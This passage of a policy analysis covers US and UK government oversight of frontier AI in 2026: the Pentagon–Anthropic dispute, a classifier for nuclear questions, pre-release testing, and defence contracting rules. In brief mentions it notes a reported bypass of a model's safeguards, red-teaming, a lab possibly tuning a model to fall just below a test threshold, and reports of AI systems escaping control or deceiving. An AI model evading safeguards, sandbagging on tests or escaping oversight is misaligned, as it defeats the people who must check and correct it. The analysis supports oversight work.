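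Anthropic depended on the government less than the government's threats implied. The company told the San Francisco court that the full sanctions could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50% to 100%. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. The D.C. Circuit upheld its exclusion from the Pentagon's systems in September, but its share sale still succeeded in November.

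### What other labs accepted

OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the action against Anthropic, according to *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal* (Huamani, 2026). The deal reportedly included a "safety layer". In a leaked note to his staff, Amodei called this "safety theater". He was writing about his company's main rival on the day it took over his company's role, which is a reason to discount his judgment somewhat.

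According to the Pentagon's published description, the seven companies that joined its classified networks in May accepted "lawful operational use". Axios reported that other model-makers had agreed to the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic refused. The May wording might be slightly narrower, since "operational" could exclude some uses, or it might just describe the same clause differently.

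The limits in a "lawful use" clause are set by the government itself. The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in a directive that the department can rewrite without Congress's approval. Anthropic's complaint about surveillance was that the law has fallen behind the technology. A lab that accepts the clause is relying on legislators and courts to prevent the uses that worry it.

The full contracts are not public, and several important points depend on them:

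- They may or may not let a lab train its model to refuse certain military requests. OpenAI says it rejected a draft that asked for "minimal refusal rates", so at least one lab negotiated over this.
- They may give the Pentagon alone the power to decide whether a use is lawful, or provide some way for a lab to object.
- If the law changes, a lab may have to support newly legal uses or may be able to withdraw.

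Without these details, it is impossible to tell how far the other labs' positions differ from Anthropic's. A company that signed an "all lawful uses" clause could still supply a model that is bad at, or tends to refuse, the two tasks Anthropic ruled out by contract, or it could have given up all its safeguards.

### The effect on other suppliers

In her dissent, Henderson predicted that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk being labelled a security threat itself. There is good evidence that contractors were afraid. Trade associations told the San Francisco court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings. In April, a person in the contracting industry said that companies worried about losing work over "past corporate decisions or public stances", according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation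 was 'illegal and baseless'*.

The same article quotes the head of the Information Technology Industry Council welcoming Lin's August ruling because it "removes uncertainty" for businesses, but the D.C. Circuit brought that uncertainty back a month later.

Even if the designation frightened other labs, it may not have changed their behaviour. On February 24, before any designation, Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised concerns like Anthropic's. If he was right, those labs did not need a threat to accept his terms. Commercial ambition would explain their choice equally well, since Anthropic's expulsion opened up valuable work on classified networks. Better evidence of deterrence would be a lab that proposed a limit in early 2026 and dropped it after seeing what happened to Anthropic. No such case is public, but a lab that had backed down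 would have little reason to disclose it.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Thirty-eight people working in AI also warned the San Francisco court that the sanctions would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. These filings suggest that the threat of sanctions had not silenced individuals, although companies with contracts to lose may be more cautious.

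Other AI companies may draw different lessons from Anthropic's experience, depending on how much they rely on military revenue. Anthropic lost its place on the classified networks but had a surge in consumer downloads, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), and its civilian business kept growing. A large lab might conclude that it can refuse the Pentagon's terms and stay in business. A small company that earns most of its money from defence could not survive the same treatment, so the designation probably deters the suppliers that depend most on the military from refusing.

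The dispute has had little direct effect on civilian AI rules. The designation did not remove any of Anthropic's duties under state or European law, and the company can still restrict what ordinary customers do with Claude. But the dispute exposed a weakness in relying on companies' own usage policies to control dangerous AI. Such policies last only while the customer accepts them, and the Pentagon, which has the most dangerous potential uses, can punish a company that refuses to change them.

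### An unanswered question for Congress

In March, former officials and policy experts, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden, sent lawmakers a letter calling the designation "a profound departure from its intended purpose". Congress has not settled whether a supplier may limit military use of its model. A bill proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would address the Pentagon's use of AI.

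Both sides' arguments support legislation by Congress. The Pentagon says that law, not a vendor, should set the limits, while Anthropic says that surveillance law is out of date. A statute that banned mass surveillance of Americans with AI and required human control over lethal attacks would meet both objections, and it would bind every supplier and every future defence secretary. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or for lethal attacks without human control, so by its own account it would give up little. It might still resist, because a statute, unlike a statement of intent, would prevent it from changing course if an adversary fielded autonomous weapons first.

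Congress could also leave those uses alone and amend the 2018 law so that a supply-chain risk designation requires deception or hostile intent, as Henderson believes it already does. The Pentagon could still stop buying from a lab whose terms it disliked, which even Lin accepted, but it could not use that law to make other contractors drop the lab.

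## Security agencies and the testing of new models

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the armed forces may use a model. Other security officials worry that anyone could use one to cause harm, for example by breaking into a bank's computers or making a biological weapon. That worry is a main reason for pre-release testing, in which a government body examines a model before the public can use it.

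Pre-release testing is the best evidence that security agencies can strengthen oversight of commercial AI. In 2026, a US administration that disliked AI regulation reviewed new models and delayed at least one because it feared cyberattacks. But the review criteria are secret, the main testing office has little money, and the government's most drastic decision was not based on a formal test.

### Two institutes with new names

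Britain and the United States each had an AI Safety Institute by 2024, and new governments renamed both in 2025.

Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025 that the country's institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, he explained the change in a letter to a parliamentary committee (UK Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, 2025). The institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

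Kyle denied that much had changed, telling the UK Parliament in a statement that the new name reflected the priorities the staff had "always focussed on". The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. He was less satisfied, saying that the government had earlier promised to tackle a wider range of harms through the renamed institute and that it was unclear whether any plan for them remained. Kyle may have described the staff's work accurately, but the change ended any expectation that the renamed institute would examine problems such as a model that ranks job applicants unfairly.

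In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and on foreign influence through adversaries' AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). This work is roughly national security, although CIO Dive quoted Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

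MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name, and attributed this to support from both parties, industry groups and the public. Trump was dismantling Biden's AI policies, so a testing office with a security purpose was probably easier to keep than one with "safety" in its name.

CAISI, which is part of the US standards institute NIST, tests models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026. Companies often supply versions with safeguards weakened or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If a model refuses to write malicious code, testers learn little about whether it could, and a clever user might get around the refusal. Experts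 from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

By May 5, 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The number of models evaluated may be smaller, since testers can evaluate the same model more than once.

CAISI has a much smaller budget than the British institute, although most of the leading labs are American. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counted about $15 million for 2026 by including half of a two-year loan, and reported that the British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

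The extra money seems to improve the British institute's testing. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and its sister model Fable list several vulnerabilities found by British testers but none found by CAISI. American findings may have stayed confidential. The British institute also has closer links to the rest of its government. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's electronic-intelligence agency, became its interim director.

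Neither institute can order a company to change a model or hold it back.

### A classifier for nuclear questions

Some dangers are hard for a company to assess alone because the relevant knowledge is secret. A lab can't easily tell whether its model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon if it doesn't know which details matter.

In April 2024, Anthropic began working on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. They first assessed Claude and then developed a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones.

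Staff at the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, trying to draw dangerous answers out of it. They used what they learned to compile a list of signs that distinguish work on weapons from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, the NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to see it. Anthropic then turned the list into a classifier that could work in real time.

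To test the classifier, Anthropic and the NNSA had to avoid exposing nuclear secrets or users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated more than 300 artificial ones (FedScoop, *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then improved the classifier and repeated the process.

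In results Anthropic published in August 2025, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear-weapons prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

Although the test produced no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%. The three figures together imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, so a test with 300 prompts would have included only about 80 harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) also reported that Anthropic used the artificial prompts for both training and testing. If the same prompts served both purposes, the results would overstate how well the classifier handles new questions.

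False alarms matter because most people who ask about nuclear topics are harmless. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 such conversations are dangerous. A classifier that caught 95% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, would flag nine or ten dangerous conversations and about 100 harmless ones.

Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations in which people were only discussing events. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic reported that the classifier performed well on real conversations, but gave no error rates for them.

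The nuclear classifier is the clearest example of a security agency improving a civilian AI product. Anthropic had commercial reasons to want a safeguard, including its reputation, but only the government could supply the expertise. But the partnership gave the government no new authority. Anthropic decides what to do about flagged conversations, and other labs can copy the method or ignore it. Cooperating with the NNSA also did not stop the Pentagon from designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk about six months later.

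### Mythos and the June 2026 order

Cyberattacks affected policy much more than nuclear weapons did. Anthropic's Mythos model is very good at finding security flaws in software, which a hospital can repair or a criminal can use to shut down the hospital's systems.

Within a month of the model's announcement in April 2026, the White House was considering official clearance for new models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described a sharp change from the White House's earlier policy of trying to beat China through rapid innovation without guardrails.

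Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a model, and officials had considered making reviews mandatory. But Trump postponed the signing that day, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). He said the United States was ahead of China and that he would not risk losing that advantage. He also mentioned the jobs AI was creating.

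The venture capitalist David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI czar in March, reportedly helped persuade Trump to wait. The Brennan Center writes that Sacks dropped his opposition once the window was cut to 30 days.

The security threat thus led to the review, and the argument about the AI race helped to shorten it. Trump was talking about the American lead in general, not about military needs. Commercial interests could also explain the shorter review, since a lab that waits three months to release a model loses three months of sales.

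Trump signed the final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, 60 days to set up the scheme. Its main provisions on testing are:

- The agencies must develop a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
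- The director of the NSA decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting the head of CISA and two White House officials.
- Developers may ask whether a model is covered, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners.
- Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

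The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before the public launch, so the public might have to wait longer.

The order has no penalty for a company that declines to take part. The Brennan Center points out that the order also doesn't specify what happens if officials and the developer still disagree when the 30 days run out.

Trump's refusal to create a licensing system reflects the limits of his power as well as his dislike of regulation. Just Security argued that he could not lawfully have imposed one unless Congress passed a new law or an existing one allowed it.

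Some of the agencies were not ready for the work. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials, the Brennan Center reports, and the Treasury knows about threats to banks but has little wider expertise in AI. The NSA had largely escaped the cuts. The order does not mention CAISI, the office with the most experience testing frontier models, and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role.

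### Export controls and a delayed launch

The government's first major intervention bypassed the new scheme. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. As a result, the public lost access to them. Amazon had apparently reported a way around Fable's safeguards.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on a formal test or an agreed threshold. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but its findings had little influence on what Transformer describes as a struggle among people close to the president. The government later allowed the models to return.

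Two weeks later, OpenAI went through a process closer to the one the order describes. The company showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and, at their request, launched it on June 26 for only a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad launch by July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The delay lasted only about 12 days, but it shows that security officials can change a commercial release. It is less clear whether they relied on test results or were just being cautious after Mythos.

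Critics on the left and right say the scheme is voluntary in name only. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls it "de facto" licensing. The libertarian Cato Institute calls it a "licensing system in disguise" and thinks it is worse than formal licensing because companies have almost no way to dispute a decision. Legally, the order rules out licensing, and export controls are a separate power, but a lab deciding whether to submit its next model will still take into account what happened to Fable.

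### The unpublished framework

On August 3, the White House announced that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework. It did not disclose the document, the tests or the date when companies would start using them, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also would not say who had seen the framework.

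Two days later, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026), published in Defense One, described safety measures the White House was secretly developing with companies. Lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". The talks also involved commercial interests, because technology companies were suggesting ways to keep federal contracts flowing.

Several senators wrote to the administration asking for details of the framework, which was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026) noted then in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump also asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. According to ABC News, the administration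 has not explained how it will check that they comply.

CAISI lost influence over the same period. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising a Wall Street Journal story, reports that in June officials told the center to pause public reports on the models it reviewed while they implemented the order.

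The center still publishes some of its research, although ABC News reported in November that it had stopped. NIST's list of the center's publications includes a page on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and guidance on handling incidents during training. A draft on how to measure the extra abilities that AI gives people is open for comment until February 2027. The pause in publishing seems to apply mainly to models that American companies submit. Publishing reports on Chinese models while keeping American results private may protect national security, but it also helps American companies compete.

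Control of AI policy then moved closer to the president and the intelligence agencies. On September 29, Trump ordered officials to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Days later, he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

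The administration also planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News that politicians might alter or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others hoped being closer to Trump would bring the center more influence and perhaps more money.

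American security concerns can also hinder foreign testers. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British institute until US officials had reviewed them, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The White House wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners. Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, includes another explanation, "Because they're American companies". If the labs agree, the British testers, who are better funded than the American ones, will have to wait for the US review and may have less time to test models before release.

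### Is the secrecy justified?

There are good reasons to keep parts of a cyber benchmark secret. The test questions could show attackers which methods work, and a lab that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold.

But these reasons do not justify hiding the procedure. The government could, without revealing any tests, publish who makes each decision, how long it may take and how a company can appeal. It could also publish a short explanation of why it delayed a model, without technical details.

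Secrecy may also favour large companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could secretly approve a friend's model and block a competitor's. That example is hypothetical, but outsiders would struggle to notice such a case under the current rules.

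Some supporters of the NSA's role also want more openness. In a June 26 letter to two White House officials, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, praised the agency's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and warned that foreign states might steal American AI or tamper with it (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He also asked the officials to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible, because outside researchers learn from the research and businesses can use it to avoid unsafe Chinese models.

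Budd's proposal is close to what the United States had before June, and it would give outsiders some way to judge the testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly calls for verifiable evidence instead of "institutional faith".

### An agency that tests models and uses them

The NSA has its own uses for the models it assesses, and it reportedly used Mythos for offensive cyber operations. The White House order also makes it US policy to "cultivate America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities" and directs officials to help agencies get covered models for cyber defence.

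This could distort the NSA's judgement. The agency might overlook a flaw in a model that it wants to use soon, or support limits on other customers that leave its own access intact. During the 30 days, it might also use the model to find flaws in widely used software and keep them secret for spying instead of reporting them.

There is no public evidence that the NSA has done any of this. The agency also does not fully control what happens to a model. The White House, for example, limited the NSA's access to Mythos 5.

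The best argument for giving the NSA this job is that people who break into foreign networks know what makes a hacking tool useful. A civilian office would need years to learn the same things. The order makes the government's access to models subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality and use. These rules could stop the NSA from using a model for operations during a review, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

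Britain offers an alternative, an institute within a civilian department that can draw on intelligence expertise without letting an intelligence agency decide which models need special treatment. CAISI was moving in a similar direction, with a task force of experts from across government contributing to its evaluations.

Congress could restore that arrangement, but the proposals so far are modest. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI a basis in law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules currently allow, according to Transformer. The draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million. Some lawmakers have also discussed moving the center to the Energy, State or Defense Department, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting economic growth creates a conflict of interest. The Defense Department would have a different conflict of interest.

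Other proposals would make testing compulsory. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the Energy Department to review advanced AI systems. Brad Carson, who opposes preemption of state AI laws, called the June order's testing provisions "positive steps forward" and urged Congress to make them mandatory, Roll Call reports. A statute would let the government stop a release without using export controls, and would make it easier for companies to challenge its decisions in court.

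### Dangers that the tests leave out

The June order's threshold depends only on a model's cyber ability. A model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, so the 30-day procedure would not apply. CAISI might still test it under one of its own agreements, since biological and chemical weapons remain part of its work.

Security agencies are even less concerned with discrimination, invasions of privacy and chatbots that harm vulnerable users. Supporters of a narrow remit can argue that a small team does better work on a few severe dangers, and that other regulators know more about hiring or consumer protection. A narrow remit also helped CAISI survive a change of government.

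This argument works only if somebody else deals with the other harms. Kyle said his department was doing so in Britain. In the United States, the Justice Department joined the legal challenge to Colorado's law against AI discrimination, and no federal AI law would replace it. The lawsuit did not concern cyberattacks or the armed forces, so opposition to regulation explains this gap better than the focus on security does.

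## Pentagon purchasing rules as safety requirements

The Pentagon can impose duties on its AI suppliers that Congress has not imposed on the whole industry, because a company must accept a contract's terms to get the work. By contrast, the June 2026 scheme for government testing of new models is voluntary.

Pentagon purchasing rules work best against theft and sabotage, because a lab that protects a model for the military usually protects it for everyone else too. They do much less to protect the public from a model's behaviour. They bind only suppliers, and the Pentagon can waive them or keep the results secret.

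### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Kirsten Gillibrand (D-New York) proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the bill as a way to use the Pentagon's purchasing power before Congress passes broader AI rules.

The defense secretary would have 180 days to issue regulations for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. Those companies would have to:

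- disclose their security practices, who has access to their models' weights and training, any suspected serious incidents, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being prompted. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy.)
- certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate and complete
- report national-security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering them
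- report material vulnerabilities and worrying conduct by a model within seven days of discovering that the issue is material.

A lab can delay reporting more easily under the seven-day deadline than under the 72-hour one, because it usually knows when it discovered a theft but has some freedom to decide when a model's odd behaviour became "material".

Gillibrand's earlier bill, S. 4656, shows what might count as worrying conduct. It includes deception, abilities related to chemical or biological weapons, and automated research towards more powerful AI, if the company had not already told the Pentagon about them (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). All of these also matter to civilians.

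The October bill would require a lab to tell the Pentagon about weak security, but the bill's security guidance is voluntary, so the lab would not necessarily have to fix the problem. The Pentagon could, however, switch to another supplier.

The sponsors gave Vincent different reasons for the bill. Gillibrand said the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", while Banks wanted to stop insiders and foreign adversaries from stealing American technology. Fear of theft helped persuade a Republican to support new duties on AI companies.

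The $100 million threshold could leave out important suppliers. OpenAI's 2025 agreement would meet the threshold if measured by its maximum value, but not if measured by the small sum the Pentagon had committed by March 2026. Deals at nominal prices would fall below the threshold even if they gave many officials access to a model. The duties might not apply to Anthropic either, because the Pentagon has excluded the company from its systems.

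### A stolen model

Suppose the regulations are in force and a lab whose contract is large enough to be covered discovers that an employee has copied its newest model's weights to a server abroad. The lab sells the same model to banks and hospitals.

| Time | What happens | Who must be told under the October bill |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | The lab discovers the theft | Nobody yet |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | The 72 hours run out | The Pentagon |
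| Wednesday of the second week | Engineers conclude that the stolen files reveal a material flaw in the model's safeguards | Nobody yet |
| Wednesday of the third week | The seven days run out | The Pentagon |
| Within 90 days of the last certification | The lab certifies that its account of its security is accurate and complete | The Pentagon |

The certification makes it riskier to hide the theft. Executives who kept quiet about it would later have to sign a statement they knew was false, and lying to a federal agency can be a crime.

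According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, Gillibrand's earlier bill would require the lab to report how the theft happened, which systems it affected, whether anyone had accessed or altered the weights, and what the lab was doing about it. The defense secretary would then notify Congress's two Armed Services Committees within seven days.

The public might learn nothing from these reports. Some secrecy is reasonable at first, because an announcement could warn the thief or encourage others to look for the stolen files. But the hospitals and banks would also want to know about the flaw in the safeguards, and the rules only require telling the Pentagon.

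Other laws would fill only part of this gap. California's SB 53 counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The July text of the FRONTIER Act from Representative Trahan's office (2026) has no such condition, but Congress has not passed the act. If the lab is publicly traded, investors might hear about the theft first. A 2023 US Securities and Exchange Commission rule gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cyberattack once they decide it is material, unless the attorney general delays disclosure on security or safety grounds.

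### Other duties in the defence bills

Congress had already ordered security rules for AI contractors in the defence authorisation act for 2026. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop standards against insider threats, tampering and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). The Pentagon must then apply them to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it.

Section 1513 also requires the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Basumallik and colleagues expect the Pentagon to favour speed. Hegseth's January strategy said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend.

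Another provision, section 1533, requires a common method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, due in June 2027. The Pentagon then has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Systems do not count as major if they have fewer than 500 users a year or are used only for research or testing. As Basumallik and colleagues point out, the user threshold could exclude some of the most powerful models if only a few specialists have access to them.

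The draft defense bills for 2027 went further. The version that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June included testing requirements for military AI, a central record of incidents, and security standards for AI agents (Breaking Defense, 2026). *Gillibrand Highlights Wins In FY2027 Defense Bill* (2026), from the senator's office, also lists a ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons, limits on its use for domestic surveillance, and a duty to report attempts to steal or compromise the Pentagon's models. Most of these provisions restrict the Pentagon more than its suppliers.

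One proposal for suppliers was an "AI bill of materials". Contractors that use AI would have to submit this list of components before winning a contract and report changes within 48 hours, according to PolicyRisk's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The list would help officials find out which products contained a stolen or faulty model.

*New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes a House subcommittee's proposal for a reporting programme that would protect disclosures by contractors and by subcontractors at any level. Including subcontractors matters because much of the military's AI reaches it through companies like Palantir. A separate amendment from Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, would cover AI contractors of any size but offer them only guidance. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) states that no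 contractor would have to adopt the recommended measures.

The Banks–Gillibrand bill had not become law by December 8, 2026, but parts of it could still pass in the defence act. Banks told Fox he had worked on language in the act that would require AI contractors to report potential insider threats. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on December 8 without announcing which AI provisions had survived. The House and Senate still had differences, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

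The annual defence bill can also reduce what the Pentagon knows about its suppliers. Gledhill warned in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* that the 2026 bill would cut testing requirements and the cost data that contractors disclose.

### The Orange Book

The Pentagon has tried before to make commercial technology more secure through its purchasing. In 1983, a computer security centre at the National Security Agency published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. The military wanted to buy commercial computers but needed some assurance that users could not read secrets they were not cleared to see.

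The centre evaluated products without charging the manufacturers and published a list of the results. It graded them on a scale from D to A1:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| D | None. The product failed to qualify for a higher level |
| C1 | Users log in and can control who reads their files |
| C2 | The system also records what each user does, and clears old data from memory before another user can see it |
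| B1 | The system labels data, for example as "secret", and enforces the labels even if a file's owner wants to share it |
| B2 | Designers follow a formal security model and look for hidden ways to leak data |
| B3 | A small core checks every attempt to reach data, and is simple enough to test thoroughly |
| A1 | The same features as B3, with a mathematical proof that the design is secure |

The levels combined security features with evidence that they worked. At the top, the features stayed the same, but the requirements for evidence became much stricter.

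The Orange Book influenced products that civilians also bought. In 1987, a federal policy told agencies to bring shared computers with sensitive data up to the book's C2 level within five years. This gave manufacturers a reason to build C2 features, such as individual logins and records of user activity, into their standard systems. Those features are now normal in business software. Banks and other companies had their own reasons to want them, so the Pentagon probably sped up a change that would have come anyway.

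The criteria also influenced later standards. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain published their own version in 1991. North American and European governments then combined their approaches in the Common Criteria, which became an international standard in 1999 and is still in use.

Manufacturers lost interest in the Orange Book because an evaluation could take years and applied to only one version of a product. Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 received a C2 rating in July 1995, about two months after the company released the next version. The rating also covered only computers not connected to a network, at a time when businesses were connecting theirs.

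The highest levels had too few customers. Digital Equipment Corporation spent years building an A1 version of its VAX computer system, then cancelled it in 1990 before its release because demand looked weak and export controls would have made it hard to sell abroad. Government agencies often bought cheaper or newer products that had no rating. The Pentagon formally withdrew the Orange Book in 2002.

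Pentagon tests of AI could face the same timing problem. Labs release new frontier models every few months, but section 1533 allows more than two years between the act's passage and the first required assessments. The Banks–Gillibrand bill avoids this delay because it calls for reports instead of ratings, but a lab could report everything on time and still have poor security.

The Orange Book was more useful to private buyers than today's testing of frontier models because anyone could read its criteria and see which products had passed. A bank could use the Pentagon's work when choosing a computer, but it cannot use the White House's 2026 framework in the same way because that framework is unpublished.

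### What a contract cannot do

A purchasing rule does not bind a lab that stays out of the military market, and it may not bind every supplier. The labs' 2025 prototype agreements were "other transactions", which fall outside the government's main purchasing rules. Tillipman explains that such a deal contains only the safeguards the two sides negotiate. If the Pentagon put its new security standards only into its ordinary purchasing regulations, it would have to add them to these agreements one by one.

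Contract terms can also change quickly and with little scrutiny. OpenAI announced new limits on domestic surveillance within days of its February 2026 deal with the Pentagon. Tillipman attributes the change to public backlash, including a user boycott, rather than formal review. The new clause prohibits the military from "intentionally" using OpenAI's system to spy on Americans, which she notes could still permit a search that gathers information about them incidentally. Most of the contract is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether another clause addresses this.

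The Pentagon can also waive its own requirements. Hegseth's January strategy created a Barrier Removal Board to waive "blockers" to the use of AI, and these could include testing. Congress has partly addressed this for autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days of waiving its policy on these weapons, and to give its reasons in an unclassified notice. Congress could require the same when the Pentagon excuses an AI supplier from a safety duty.

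If a supplier breaks its contract, the Pentagon decides how to respond, and it may not want to punish a company whose model it is using in a war. If the Pentagon breaks the contract, Tillipman writes, the supplier must usually keep working and seek money later, in a dispute that can last months or years. A hospital patient harmed by a stolen model would not be a party to the contract and generally could not sue to enforce it.

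The federal False Claims Act provides a limited exception. It lets whistleblowers sue contractors that defraud the government and receive part of the money recovered. An engineer who knew that a lab had falsely certified its security might therefore have a case. The rest would go to the government, and the patient would receive nothing.

### One buyer, everyone's product

Supporters of purchasing rules reply that a large enough buyer can change what a company sells to everyone. Axios calls the Pentagon the federal government's biggest technology buyer. Purchasing rules can also affect more than the products the government buys. The defence act for 2019 barred federal agencies from buying equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and from doing business with most companies that used it. Contractors therefore had to check their own offices and networks, including parts unrelated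 to government work.

This reply is convincing for the security of model weights. A lab that vets its staff and restricts access to its weights to satisfy the Pentagon also makes it harder for criminals to steal the model that hospitals use. The lab could keep a military version on separate, better-protected computers, but the two versions would probably share most of their training, so a thief could learn a lot about the military one from the civilian one.

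The argument that Pentagon purchasing rules would also make civilian AI safer is less convincing for how a model behaves. A lab could give the military a more reliable version and leave the civilian one unchanged, just as Anthropic built separate Claude Gov models.

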